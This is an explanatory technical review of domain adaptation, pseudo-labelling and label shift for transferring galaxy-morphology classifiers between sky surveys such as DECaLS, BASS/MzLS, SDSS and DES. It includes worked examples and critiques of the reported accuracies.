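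*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that wrong pseudo-labels are usually most common early in training, so accuracy at that stage affects how strong the bias becomes. Arazo and colleagues tested pseudo-labelling on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs in ten classes. With 4,000 labelled images, simple pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4%, and training on blends of two images and their labels reduced it to 7.2%. With only 500 labelled images, the error rate was 32.1% even with blending. Each batch of 100 images then contained about one true label, so they set a minimum number of labelled images per batch.

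They also added a penalty that pushes the average prediction towards equal class sizes, to stop the network from putting every image in one class. This suits CIFAR-10, whose classes are equally large. In a sky survey where spirals far outnumber irregular galaxies, the same penalty would push the network towards labelling some spirals as irregular.

### From DECaLS to BASS/MzLS, step by step

*From Galaxy Zoo DECaLS to BASS/MzLS* adapts the method of Wang and colleagues to Galaxy Zoo's tree of questions:

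1. Train a source network on DECaLS images and volunteers' votes, leaving out galaxies that both surveys imaged.
2. Compute representations for the 248,088 unlabelled BASS/MzLS galaxies. For each question, sort them into one cluster per answer with spherical k-means, which compares only the directions of the representations.
3. Give a pseudo-label to each galaxy whose cosine similarity to its cluster centre exceeds a threshold. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
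4. Retrain the feature extractor, the part of the network that computes the representation, so that the pseudo-labels get higher scores. Keep the final classifier's weights fixed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on each pass through the data.

The k-means centres start from the classifier's weights, so that each cluster is matched to an answer. The weights for "strong bar", for example, point in the direction that gives that answer its highest score. Random starting points would produce clusters that aren't matched to any answer. Fixing the weights keeps the meaning of each answer from changing as the pseudo-labels change.

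This version also needs no source images during adaptation. Wang and colleagues used such a version to adapt a classifier from computer-generated images to real photographs in 12 classes. Average accuracy rose from 52.4% to 87.5%, or to 88.6% when they kept using the source images.

The threshold starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.02 with each pass, so a galaxy's representation must at first lie within about 26 degrees of a cluster centre, and after ten passes within about 46 degrees. Ye and colleagues started with a strict threshold because a wide search early on could make training unstable.

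For a galaxy with representation f and pseudo-label weights w, the loss is

−Σ log softmax( f · w / τ ), with τ = 0.05,

summed over the ten questions. Softmax turns the scores for all the answers to a question into probabilities. Suppose f and the weights have length 1, and the similarity is 0.80 for "bar" and 0.70 for "no bar". Dividing by 0.05 gives scores of 16 and 14, and so a probability of 88% for "bar". Without the division it would be 52%.

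This loss depends only on the differences between the scores for each question. If all of a question's scores rise equally, the loss stays the same, but the α values used to measure the network's uncertainty increase. The adaptation therefore does not directly calibrate the network's uncertainty on BASS/MzLS images. Ye and colleagues still recommend using the resulting uncertainties to select galaxies. Their example images support this, since bars look less clear in the galaxies with high uncertainty.

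### Accuracy question by question

Of the 3,618 test galaxies in the overlap, 835 had enough votes and a clear majority on the first question. The table shows the source network's accuracy on DECaLS and on BASS/MzLS, then the adapted network's accuracy on the same BASS/MzLS images.

| Question | BASS/MzLS test galaxies | Source network, DECaLS | Source network, BASS/MzLS | Adapted network, BASS/MzLS |
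|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth or featured | 835 | 94.8% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| Disc seen edge-on | 204 | 98.8% | 86.7% | 92.6% |
| Spiral arms | 165 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 93.3% |
| Bar | 133 | 82.1% | 75.9% | 83.4% |
| Bulge size | 129 | 77.4% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| Roundness | 179 | 93.6% | 90.5% | 87.7% |
| Bulge of edge-on disc | 16 | 93.2% | 81.2% | 87.5% |
| Winding of arms | 98 | 79.1% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
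| Number of arms | 79 | 74.9% | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| Merging | 341 | 87.3% | 97.3% | 96.7% |

For "smooth or featured", the question with the most test galaxies, adaptation recovered 4.1 of the 11.4 points lost. The remaining gap of 7.3 points is about six times the statistical uncertainty. Ye and colleagues conclude that adaptation made the network perform comparably to how it did on DECaLS, but that does not hold for this question.

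The claim holds better for bars, where the adapted network classified 111 of 133 galaxies correctly, up from 101. Its accuracy of 83.4% is slightly above the DECaLS figure, but the uncertainty is about 3 points because there are so few galaxies. The results for bulge size and arm winding are also close to those on DECaLS, with similar uncertainties.

For edge-on discs, adaptation recovered about half of the loss. Before adaptation, precision on this question was 99.0% but accuracy was only 86.7%, so very few of the 27 errors can have been confusions between "yes" and "no". In most of them, the network probably gave no valid answer because it had already classified the galaxy as smooth. Better answers to the first question may therefore explain part of the improvement on later ones.

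Classification by roundness got worse, with five fewer galaxies classified correctly. Ye and colleagues call this an acceptable trade-off and don't identify the cause. One possible cause is that the cluster assumption fails here, because smooth galaxies range continuously from round to cigar-shaped, so k-means has to draw its boundaries through crowded regions.

The DECaLS column comes from different galaxies, so it is not a reliable upper limit. Even before adaptation, the network was better at recognising mergers (97.3% against 87.3%) and counting spiral arms on BASS/MzLS than on DECaLS. The BASS/MzLS images are blurrier, which should not make these tasks easier, so the galaxies in that test set were probably easier to classify. A fairer comparison would use the source network's accuracy on DECaLS images of the same test galaxies. Ye and colleagues obtained those images but did not report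 the result.

In a further check against newer votes that cover the BASS/MzLS region, the adapted network was 90.0% accurate on "smooth or featured" (552 galaxies) and 76.8% on bars (125 galaxies). The paper gives no scores for the unadapted network on these votes, so this check does not measure the gain from adaptation.

The adapted network's predictions for "smooth or featured" also matched Zoobot's for 96.6% of 227,262 galaxies. This is stronger evidence than a match with an unadapted network would be, because Zoobot was trained on some BASS/MzLS labels. But both networks were also trained on DECaLS votes, so they may share some errors.

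### DeepAstroUDA and unknown classes

The threshold in step 3 can keep an unfamiliar object out of training, but the finished network still assigns it to a known class. Ćiprijanović and colleagues designed *DeepAstroUDA* (2023) to separate such objects during adaptation. They presented it as the first successful adaptation between two real astronomical surveys.

The network trains on three losses together. One is the ordinary classification loss on the source labels. Another is a pairwise loss that compares each target image with images from earlier batches of both surveys. A pair counts as similar if the network ranks the most likely classes in the same order for both images. This ranking covers the top three classes when there are three in total, and the top seven when there are ten. Training increases the dot product p₁ · p₂ of the two images' class probabilities for similar pairs and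 decreases it for other pairs.

For example, the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) rank the classes in the same order, and their dot product is 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.49. The dot product approaches 1 only if the network gives nearly all the probability for both images to the same class, so training pushes it to classify both confidently as that class. If the network ranked the classes wrongly for both images, the loss reinforces the error.

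The entropy loss separates known from unknown classes. Entropy H is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 100%, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. For a boundary ρ and a margin m,

loss = −|H − ρ| if |H − ρ| > m, and 0 otherwise.

With nine known classes, entropy in bits ranges from 0 to 3.17, and ρ starts halfway, at 1.58. If m is 1.1, a galaxy with a 95% probability for one class has an entropy of 0.44, and training makes the network even more certain of its class. A galaxy with equal probabilities for all nine classes has an entropy of 3.17, and training pushes it away from the known classes. A galaxy with its probability split evenly between three classes has an entropy equal to ρ, so this loss has no effect on it.

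This works if the network spreads its probabilities across the known classes when it sees an unfamiliar object. But it might confidently classify a lensed arc as a spiral arm, and the entropy loss would then increase its confidence. The loss could also push a very noisy spiral into the unknown group.

A tuner adjusts ρ and m during training. If the total loss has not improved for more than five passes, the tuner changes ρ, then m if that does not help, and later tries other step sizes. The weight of the two adaptation losses stays at 0.005, which Ćiprijanović and colleagues chose because it performed best among values from 0.0001 to 100. If they measured performance by accuracy on the target survey, they used labels that a new survey would lack.

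On simulated Rubin images, with mergers as the unknown class, the method reached 74% accuracy going from low to high noise and 73% in the other direction. DANCE, an earlier method with a similar entropy loss, reached 37% and 46%. These comparisons come from single training runs. The team also could not reproduce DANCE's published results on everyday images, so poor settings may partly explain its low scores.

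### From SDSS to DECaLS, with lenses as the unknown class

For the test on real surveys, Ćiprijanović and colleagues used 21,784 SDSS images in nine classes and 19,840 DECaLS images in the same nine classes plus gravitational lenses. Average accuracy on DECaLS over five runs rose from 0.43 ± 0.32 without adaptation to 0.79 ± 0.10 with it. Accuracy on SDSS also rose, from 0.77 to 0.82.

In a plot of the unadapted network's representation, barred spirals from each survey overlapped with round smooth galaxies from the other. This resembles the class swap that makes the distance between two surveys small even though every label is wrong. With adaptation, the classes matched correctly. *DeepAstroUDA* uses the adaptation losses from the start of training, which may have kept the swap from becoming established.

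The adapted network put almost 90% of the lenses in the unknown group, compared with about 80% accuracy on the known classes. Its precision, the share of that group that are lenses, would be far lower in a real search, where lenses are rarer. If the network also put 2% of other galaxies in the group, lenses would make up 83% of the group in this test, where they were roughly a tenth of the images, but only about 2% of it in the Euclid search.

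The lens labels are also doubtful. Galaxy Zoo volunteers assigned them, and the class contained at least 1,000 DECaLS images, more than all the strong lenses astronomers had confirmed before Euclid. Many of these objects were therefore probably not confirmed lenses. Ćiprijanović and colleagues note that one object labelled "lens" looks more like an edge-on galaxy with a bulge. The result is better evidence that the network can group objects volunteers found unusual than that it can find lenses.

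### Why the unadapted network did so badly

An accuracy of 43% is far below the 70.7% that Pandya and colleagues measured for an ordinary network in a transfer between nearly the same surveys. *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation for Cross-Survey Galaxy Morphology Classification and Anomaly Detection* (Ćiprijanović, Pedro and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and shorter paper on the same method, reports a simpler test with barred spirals and round smooth galaxies as the known classes and mergers as the unknown class. The table also includes a transfer from ordinary SDSS images to the survey's deep strip.

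| Transfer | Source accuracy, unadapted | Target accuracy, unadapted | Target accuracy, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDSS to DECaLS, ten classes | 0.77 ± 0.20 | 0.43 ± 0.32 | 0.79 ± 0.10 |
| SDSS to DECaLS, three classes | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| SDSS to its deep strip, ten classes | 0.76 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.37 | 0.81 ± 0.12 |
| SDSS to Legacy Surveys (Pandya and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

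The unknown class explains only part of the difference. If lenses were a tenth of the DECaLS images, the unadapted network classified about 48% of the others correctly, still a large drop from 77%. In the three-class test, the unknown class could explain almost all of it. If mergers were a quarter to a third of the target images, the network classified 75% to 84% of the others correctly, about as well as on SDSS.

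The three-class result also suggests that a change of telescope does not always swap barred and round galaxies. A complete swap would have made the network misclassify almost every DECaLS galaxy.

The choice of known classes probably had a mixed effect on accuracy. The ten-class test separates similar-looking groups, such as disturbed and merging galaxies, which makes errors more likely. But *DeepAstroUDA* left out a difficult class, "in-between round smooth", which *Galaxy Morphology Classification via Deep Semi-Supervised Learning with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) lists in the collection that supplied the DECaLS images.

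Unstable training is another likely cause. Ćiprijanović and colleagues trained a large network, ResNet50, from random weights on about 13,000 SDSS images, while Ye and colleagues had around 200,000 training images. If the ±0.32 is the standard deviation over five runs, the average would be uncertain by about 14 points, and accuracies of, for example, 74%, 74%, 45%, 11% and 11% would match the reported result. Some networks may therefore have transferred about as well as that of Pandya and colleagues while others failed almost completely.

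The class mix cannot explain the low starting point, because Ćiprijanović and colleagues selected similar numbers of each known class in both surveys, which removed most of the label shift among those classes. This also makes adaptation easier than it would be on a real target survey, where nobody can balance the classes without labels.

Filters and brightness limits are also poor explanations for the loss of accuracy. In the study by Pandya and colleagues, the mismatch between i and z filters was the same and the difference in brightness was larger, yet accuracy fell much less. The network also performed just as badly on the deep strip of SDSS, which the same telescope had imaged.

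The 36-point gain is therefore weak evidence of what adaptation would add to a well-trained network. The adapted accuracy of 79% is close to the 77.5% that Pandya and colleagues reached with alignment, though the classes differ. Some of the gain may also come from normalising each survey's images separately inside the network, which Ćiprijanović and colleagues describe as a weak form of alignment. They did not report the effect of this step alone.

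### Later methods

Researchers outside astronomy have continued to develop pseudo-label methods that allow for unknown classes. *Memory-Efficient Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes a method for target images that arrive in batches when the source images are no longer available. It models the known classes as a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Training pulls each image with a known-class pseudo-label towards the centre of its cluster and pushes every image away from the centres of other classes, which should separate new classes well from the known ones.

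Parul and colleagues compared three ways of adapting lens finders from simulations to HSC images. Without HSC labels, the best results came from a network with built-in symmetries, adapted by reducing the Wasserstein distance between its representations of simulated and HSC images. Adaptation with some HSC labels also helped the network tell lenses from spiral galaxies. But lenses were a labelled class in the simulations, so the experiment did not test whether a network can discover a class it has never trained on. Nobody seems to have run that test on reliable lenses yet, although the 6,073 sure candidates from Euclid's 2026 release would now provide enough examples.

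## When unlabelled images make a classifier worse

Suppose half the galaxies in the source survey are spirals, but only a fifth of those in the target survey are. The classifier uses only the representation of each galaxy, so if alignment makes the representations identically distributed in the two surveys, it must classify the same share of galaxies as spirals in both. If it classifies every source galaxy correctly, it will therefore classify 500 of every 1,000 target galaxies as spirals. Only 200 of them are, so at least 300 of its answers are wrong.

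Changing the share of galaxies classified as spiral only moves errors from one survey to the other. If the classifier calls a share q of each survey spiral, its source error is at least |0.5 − q| and its target error is at least |q − 0.2|, so the two errors add up to at least 0.3. Without alignment, this minimum doesn't apply, and a good enough network could classify every galaxy in both surveys correctly.

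### A lower limit on the combined error

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version for two classes. Let d_Y be the Jensen-Shannon distance between the class proportions of the two surveys, and d_Z the distance between their representations. If d_Y is at least as large as d_Z, then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

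The distance uses base-2 logarithms, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Better alignment makes d_Z smaller and raises this limit.

The proof compares the true class proportions with the predicted ones. Within each survey, they differ by at most the square root of the error. Between surveys, the predicted proportions differ by at most d_Z, because the classifier computes its predictions from the representations. Adding the three bounds gives d_Y ≤ √ε_S + d_Z + √ε_T, and squaring leads to the result.

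For the spirals, d_Y is 0.27, so the bound under perfect alignment is only 3.7%, much weaker than the 30% from direct counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. Direct counting also works for partial alignment. If the network calls 50% of source galaxies and 35% of target galaxies spiral, its error rates on source and target add up to at least 15%.

Equal class proportions remove this limit but don't make alignment safe. In an example adapted from the same paper, each image is a number. Source images are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with spirals above −0.5, and target images are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with spirals below 1.5. A classifier that calls everything between −0.5 and 1.5 a spiral is always right. Adding 1 to the source numbers and subtracting 1 from the target numbers aligns the surveys perfectly between 0 and 1, but the spirals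 are then in the upper half of that range in the source survey and the lower half in the target survey. Any classifier's error rates on the two surveys now add up to 100%, so alignment has raised λ, the lowest possible combined error, from 0 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks with an adversary on three sets of digit images whose class proportions differ. In four transfers from one set to another, accuracy on the target images rose quickly and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising. The decline fits the theorem, but long adversarial training could also harm a network in other ways.

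Astronomers often want to measure the class fraction itself, for example when they study how the share of spirals changes with distance. An astronomer who counted the aligned classifier's answers in the opening example would report 50% spirals in the target survey, which is the source survey's value, and might take the agreement between the surveys as confirmation. Class proportions are also likely to differ whenever depth differs, since a more sensitive telescope detects distant galaxies that the other survey lacks, as *Automatic Survey-Invariant Variable Star Classification* (2018) points out. Ye and colleagues relied on the two populations being the same.

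### A test with simulated air showers

Kharuk tested what happens when the distribution of the quantity being measured differs between source and target. This toy experiment used detector signals rather than galaxy images, and all the data were simulated, including the set called "experimental". The signals came from air showers, the cascades of particles that cosmic rays set off in the atmosphere. Nine detector stations, 1,500 metres apart in a square grid, each recorded a pulse, and a small network estimated the cosmic ray's energy from the nine pulses. The distribution of energies, called the spectrum, corresponds to the class proportions in a galaxy survey.

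The network learned from 40,000 labelled events with energies spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. An adversary aligned 30,000 unlabelled target events with 30,000 further simulated ones, whose spectrum represented a physicist's best guess at the true one. Kharuk could change three things separately or together: the shape of the pulses, how steeply the signal weakens with distance from the shower's centre, and the spectrum. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true target spectra, averaged over five training runs. With none of the three changed, this distance was 0.003.

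| What differs between source and target | No adaptation | Adversarial alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse shape | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Weakening with distance | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Spectrum | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Weakening with distance, and spectrum | 0.143 | 0.14 at best |

Alignment removed most of the error when only the pulses or the weakening differed. It also worked when both differed but the spectra matched, reducing the average energy error per event from 0.15 to 0.065. When only the spectrum differed, the unadapted network was already as good as it could be. Alignment then tripled the distance by pulling the estimates towards the guessed spectrum. Stronger alignment made training collapse.

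When both the weakening and the spectrum differed, alignment replaced one bias with another. The unadapted network predicted too narrow a range of target energies, and the aligned one predicted too wide a range. Kharuk's explanation is that the labelled events no longer constrained the target predictions, because the target events looked different from the simulated ones. When the two look the same, the network can't distort its target estimates without also making errors on labelled events, which training penalises. Images from two telescopes nearly always look different, so a galaxy classifier would probably lack this constraint too.

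### Reweighting the source during alignment

Kharuk's remedy is to give the simulated events weights in the alignment loss, so that both sides have the same estimated spectrum and the adversary can't use the spectrum to tell them apart. After each pass through the data, the network estimates all the energies and sorts them into ten bins. Simulated events in bin b then get the weight

w_b = share of target events in bin b / share of simulated events in bin b.

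If a bin contains 30% of the target events and 15% of the simulated ones, each simulated event in it gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.15 = 2. In the galaxy example, source spirals would get a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and other galaxies 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. With these weights, perfect alignment would no longer make any errors unavoidable.

The weights depend on the network's own estimates, so a network that overestimates energies gives too much weight to high-energy events, which reinforces the error. In tests where both the weakening and the spectrum differed and the guessed spectrum was right, ordinary alignment did better, with distances of 0.008 to 0.030 compared with about 0.05 for reweighting. When the guess's average energy was 0.3 too high, the distances were 0.09 to 0.29 for ordinary alignment and 0.03 to 0.09 for reweighting.

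Reweighting sometimes did worse than leaving the network unadapted. With all three differences present, the unadapted network had a distance of 0.07 in the harder of two cases, while reweighting with the worst guess gave about 0.12. Kharuk then used the estimated spectrum as the guess for a new round of training. Repeating this several times reduced the distance from 0.113 to 0.045 in the harder case but raised it slightly in the easier one, from 0.055 to 0.062.

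Kharuk expects ordinary alignment to cause the same bias in redshift estimates. That bias may explain part of the change in redshift distribution that Treyer and colleagues found in their HSC experiment.

### Older corrections for class proportions

If only the class proportions differ, researchers can correct for them without alignment. The Bayes formula given earlier adjusts each probability once the target proportions are known. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate those proportions from the classifier's errors on held-back source images. Suppose that it calls 90% of source spirals spiral, along with 20% of other galaxies. If it calls 34% of target galaxies spiral, the true share p satisfies

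0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.34,

so p is 20%. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but its answers must differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution. Each class must also look the same in both surveys.

The second condition rarely holds for two telescopes. Suppose blur reduces the share of spirals the classifier recognises from 90% to 60%, and the share of other galaxies it mislabels as spirals from 20% to 10%. If 20% of the target galaxies are spirals, the classifier would label 0.6 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 20% of the target galaxies as spirals. The uncorrected count would be right by chance, but the correction would change it to an estimate of no spirals (p = 0).

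Saerens and colleagues published another method in 2002 that uses the classifier's probabilities. It starts with a guess at the class proportions in the target survey, adjusts every probability with the Bayes formula, averages the results to get new proportions, and repeats until they stop changing. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) uses this method and notes that it can produce calibrated probabilities when the class proportions are unknown. But the method needs good calibration to begin with, and the galaxy networks of Pandya and colleagues had calibration errors of at least 0.24 on the target survey.

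In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested how adaptation methods perform when class proportions change along with the images. They used 14 collections of images, text and tables, varied the target proportions to make 560 source-target pairs, and trained more than 30,000 models. Adaptation often helped when the proportions stayed the same. When the proportions changed severely, all but one of the adaptation methods for images tended to do worse than a network trained on source labels alone.

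Two simple steps helped most methods. The first was to train on equal numbers of examples from each class, using pseudo-labels to balance the target data. The second was to adjust the final classifier to the estimated target proportions. Together they often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when class proportions changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same. But methods that reweight the source data during adversarial alignment, much as Kharuk's does, were often less accurate than the source-only network under severe changes in proportions. Kharuk's encouraging results may therefore not carry over to real images.

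### Choosing settings without target labels

Alignment can be harmful if its settings, such as its strength β and the length of training, are poorly chosen. Researchers who choose the setting with the highest target accuracy use target labels, which a new survey wouldn't provide. The reported accuracy can also be too high by chance. If researchers tested 20 settings with a true accuracy of 80% on 200 galaxies each, and the test errors were independent, the best score would be about 85%. The effect is smaller when the settings are tested on the same galaxies, because their scores vary together.

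*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports that most of the adaptation papers it discusses used target labels to select their models. In *RLSbench*, using target labels only to decide when to stop training raised accuracy by about 2 points on image data and about 8 on tabular data.

Among the galaxy studies, Pandya and colleagues chose which version of a network to keep without using target labels, while Brauer and colleagues and the *DeepAstroUDA* team may have used them. Pandya and colleagues scored each version by adding its source loss to its alignment loss, but this score can be misleading when class proportions differ between surveys. In the opening example, a network with no source errors and perfectly aligned representations would get the best possible score while misclassifying at least 30% of the target galaxies.

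Other label-free scores have weaknesses too. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) describes several of these scores, including average confidence on the target data and source accuracy weighted towards images that resemble the target. A network that confidently calls every galaxy a spiral would get a very high confidence score. In circular validation, the adapted model labels the target images, and researchers use those labels to adapt a second model back to the source, then check its answers against the true source labels. If the first model swaps smooth and featured galaxies, the second can swap them back, so the error could go unnoticed.

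In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when a network is chosen without target labels. They tested seven transfers between datasets, using brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease and chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. For each transfer, they chose from up to 1,350 saved versions of networks, covering nine adaptation methods. Choosing with target labels gave an average balanced accuracy of 90.8%, compared with 81.5% for the best single label-free score and 80.7% for source accuracy alone.

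Xiong and colleagues' own rule reached 84.5%. For each method, it takes the versions rated highest by each of 13 label-free scores. It then averages the predictions of all these networks and chooses the network that agrees best with this average. The best network scored about 6 points higher, but this gap is partly an artefact, because they used the same labelled images to find that network and to measure its accuracy. They also left unadapted networks out of the pool, so the results don't show whether the chosen network is better than an unadapted one.

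Kharuk proposes another rule based on agreement, with three steps:

1. Check whether adaptation is needed. Train a network to compress and rebuild source events, then apply it to target events. In the toy experiment, the rebuilding error stayed the same when only the spectrum differed, and was about 20 times larger when the pulses or the weakening differed.
2. Discard settings that often damage performance on labelled source data, with an error more than three times that of the unadapted network.
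3. Train several networks from different random starts with each remaining setting, and prefer settings for which their estimated target spectra agree.

The third step needs care because networks also agree when alignment is too weak to change anything. As alignment gets stronger, their disagreement rises to a peak, falls to a minimum and rises again. Kharuk selects the minimum after the peak. In every case in the study, the resulting error was within 25% of the lowest error found using target labels. For example, if the best distance found with labels were 0.040, the distance from this method would be at most 0.050.

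The two domain classifiers in the experiment were poor indicators of whether adaptation had worked. The adversary's loss settled at the level expected from random guessing both when adaptation succeeded and when it failed. A new domain classifier, trained afterwards on the representations, distinguished source from target with 94% accuracy after a successful adaptation, up from 83% before it. The network had kept information about how the signal weakens with distance because this information was necessary for estimating the energy correctly in both sets.

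Nobody appears to have tested Kharuk's rule on galaxy images. Its first step would probably recommend adaptation for almost any two telescopes, since noise and blur nearly always differ. Agreement between networks can also be unreliable, because they may all make the same mistake, such as calling most noisy galaxies mergers. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) suggests that it may be reasonable to choose the settings with a small set of target labels if no label-free score works.

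### Radio galaxies from the same survey

Unlabelled images can be unhelpful even when they come from the same telescope as the labelled ones. Slijepcevic and colleagues used FixMatch to sort radio galaxies into two types, depending on whether their jets are brightest near the centre or the outer ends. The labelled images came from MiraBest, a catalogue of 1,256 galaxies. The unlabelled images were either MiraBest images with their labels removed or a sample of 20,000 from the much broader Radio Galaxy Zoo catalogue. Nearly all the Radio Galaxy Zoo images came from the same radio survey as MiraBest, and the team processed both sets in the same way, so they differed mainly in how astronomers had selected the galaxies.

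The table shows accuracy on MiraBest test images, averaged over ten training runs. The standard errors range from 0.5 to 1.7 points.

| Labelled images | Labels only | With unlabelled MiraBest images | With unlabelled Radio Galaxy Zoo images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76.2% | 80.8% | 75.5% |
| 101 | 81.6% | 83.3% | 79.5% |
| 203 | 84.1% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| 301 | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.4% |
| 393 | 86.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |

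The paper describes the Radio Galaxy Zoo results as consistently worse than training on labels alone, but with 301 labels they were slightly better. The other differences are each less than two standard errors. There is stronger evidence that the broader catalogue removed the benefit of unlabelled images than that it made the classifier worse. With 50 labels, for example, the MiraBest images added 4.6 points and the Radio Galaxy Zoo images added nothing.

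Class proportions may explain much of this. A classifier trained on all the labels predicted that one type greatly outnumbers the other in the Radio Galaxy Zoo sample. Slijepcevic and colleagues then created a similar imbalance by removing images of one type from the unlabelled MiraBest data. Accuracy fell as the imbalance grew. The correlation between balance and accuracy was 0.91 or 0.85, depending on which type they removed.

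All the test images came from MiraBest, so the experiment measured performance only on the kind of galaxy that had labels. The unlabelled images might still have improved the classification of Radio Galaxy Zoo galaxies, but nobody could check this without labels for those galaxies. The choice of labelled images also affected accuracy more than FixMatch did. With 50 labels and no unlabelled images, accuracy was 81.9% if experts had been confident of the labels and 68.5% if they had been uncertain.

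### Hospital slides, satellite images and camera traps

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, ran a broader test on real changes of location, time and equipment. One task was to find tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes from a new hospital, where slides may be stained differently. Another was to classify land use in satellite images from later years, and a third was to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in new places. The table below gives results on the new data. The first three adaptation methods in it are an adversary, plain pseudo-labels and FixMatch, and the last two are described after the table.

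| Training | Hospital slides (accuracy) | Satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | Camera traps (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 82.0% | 34.8% | 0.322 |
| Adversarial alignment | 68.4% | 34.6% | 0.319 |
| Pseudo-labels | 67.7% | 33.7% | 0.303 |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 32.1% | 0.310 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% | 0.321 |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 36.3% | 0.290 |

On the hospital slides, adversarial alignment and both simple pseudo-label methods lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. The exact losses are uncertain because accuracy varied by 5 to 9 points between training runs. Differences in class proportions probably weren't the main cause, since *RLSbench* describes the proportions in these slides as nearly unchanged between hospitals. Unlabelled images can therefore do harm even when class proportions barely change.

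Noisy Student also uses pseudo-labels, but it first trains a network on the true labels and then uses that network to assign them. FixMatch assigns pseudo-labels from the start of training, when more of them are likely to be wrong, and Sagawa and colleagues suggest that its frequent updates to them may hurt performance. SwAV first learns a representation from the unlabelled images by grouping together distorted versions of the same image, then trains on the source labels, so it needs no pseudo-labels for the final classes.

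Some of the improvement on the slides needed no unlabelled images. Randomly altering the training images, including their colours, raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, which is the starting point in the table. The colour changes imitate differences in staining, much as added blur and noise can imitate images from another telescope.

For the camera traps, where the unlabelled photographs came from cameras that were not in the test, none of the methods did better than training on source labels alone. The methods also failed to help with four of the study's other five tasks, and made little difference in the fifth, detecting abusive comments. For each task, Sagawa and colleagues used labelled data from separate sources to choose the settings, such as data from a hospital used for neither training nor testing. Astronomers could do the same with a third survey that already has labels, though the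 best settings for one survey may not suit another.

For four of the tasks, the team had the true labels of the "unlabelled" data and trained ordinary networks with them. Accuracy on the satellite images rose to 58.7%, 21 points above the best result without those labels. On the camera traps, macro-F1 rose from 0.322 to 0.440. On the other two tasks, which used text, accuracy was only 2 to 3 points higher than with source labels alone.

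## Labels from the new survey and training on many surveys

Unlike unlabelled images, labels from the target survey show how probable each answer is for a given target image, p_T(y | x). But astronomers starting work on a new survey may have only a few hundred labels.

### From SDSS to DES with a few hundred labels

Domínguez Sánchez, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer learning for galaxy morphology from one survey to another*, ran an early test of how much such a small set of labels can help. They had trained a small network for each of three yes-or-no questions on 5,000 to 10,000 SDSS galaxies, and wanted to use them on DES. DES had no shape labels, so they used Galaxy Zoo votes on DECaLS images of 4,938 galaxies that DES had also imaged. DECaLS used the same camera and reached a similar depth, so the votes should suit the DES images well.

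Fine-tuning continues training an already trained network on labelled images from the new survey. The network already responds to discs and bars, so it needs far fewer examples than one trained from scratch. Domínguez Sánchez and colleagues used 500 DES galaxies for each of the first two questions and 300 for bars. The table gives recall, then precision, on DES images, except in the last row.

| Training | Disc or other features | Edge-on | Bar |
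|---|---|---|---|
| SDSS only | 48%, 92% | 91%, 76% | 57%, 35% |
| SDSS, then DES (all weights) | 95%, 91% | 96%, 86% | 89%, 73% |
| SDSS, then DES (final layers only) | 96%, 78% | 97%, 77% | 100%, 50% |
| DES only | 81%, 77% | 97%, 70% | 100%, 10% |
| SDSS only, tested on SDSS | 93%, 91% | 98%, 80% | 76%, 79% |

Without DES labels, accuracy was 81% for discs, 93% for edge-on galaxies and 95% for bars, or about 90% on average. The average doesn't show the failures on discs and bars. Only 61 of the 1,768 galaxies in the bar test had a bar, so a program that called every galaxy unbarred would have been 96.5% accurate. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 95% on all three questions. Accuracy for bars was therefore unchanged, although recall and precision for bars both rose.

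The bar result is very uncertain because only nine barred galaxies were left for testing. The fine-tuned network identified eight of them, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. It also misclassified three unbarred galaxies as barred. The network trained only on 300 DES galaxies classified every galaxy as barred.

Fine-tuning all the weights gave better precision than fine-tuning only the final layers, even though the final layers held 2.4 million of the network's 2.6 million weights. The early layers, which respond to small patterns of pixels, apparently had to adapt to the new telescope too.

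Some of the original loss came from poor calibration. The SDSS network found only 48% of the discs with a probability cut-off of 50%, but the best cut-off for DES images was 10%. A cut-off is a single number, so astronomers could probably set it with far fewer than 500 labels.

Collecting 300 usable labels also takes more work than the number suggests, because Domínguez Sánchez and colleagues trained and tested only on galaxies with strong agreement between volunteers. Only 103 of the 4,938 classified galaxies had a clear bar, so finding 50 clear bars in a new survey might require volunteers to look at about 2,400 galaxies.

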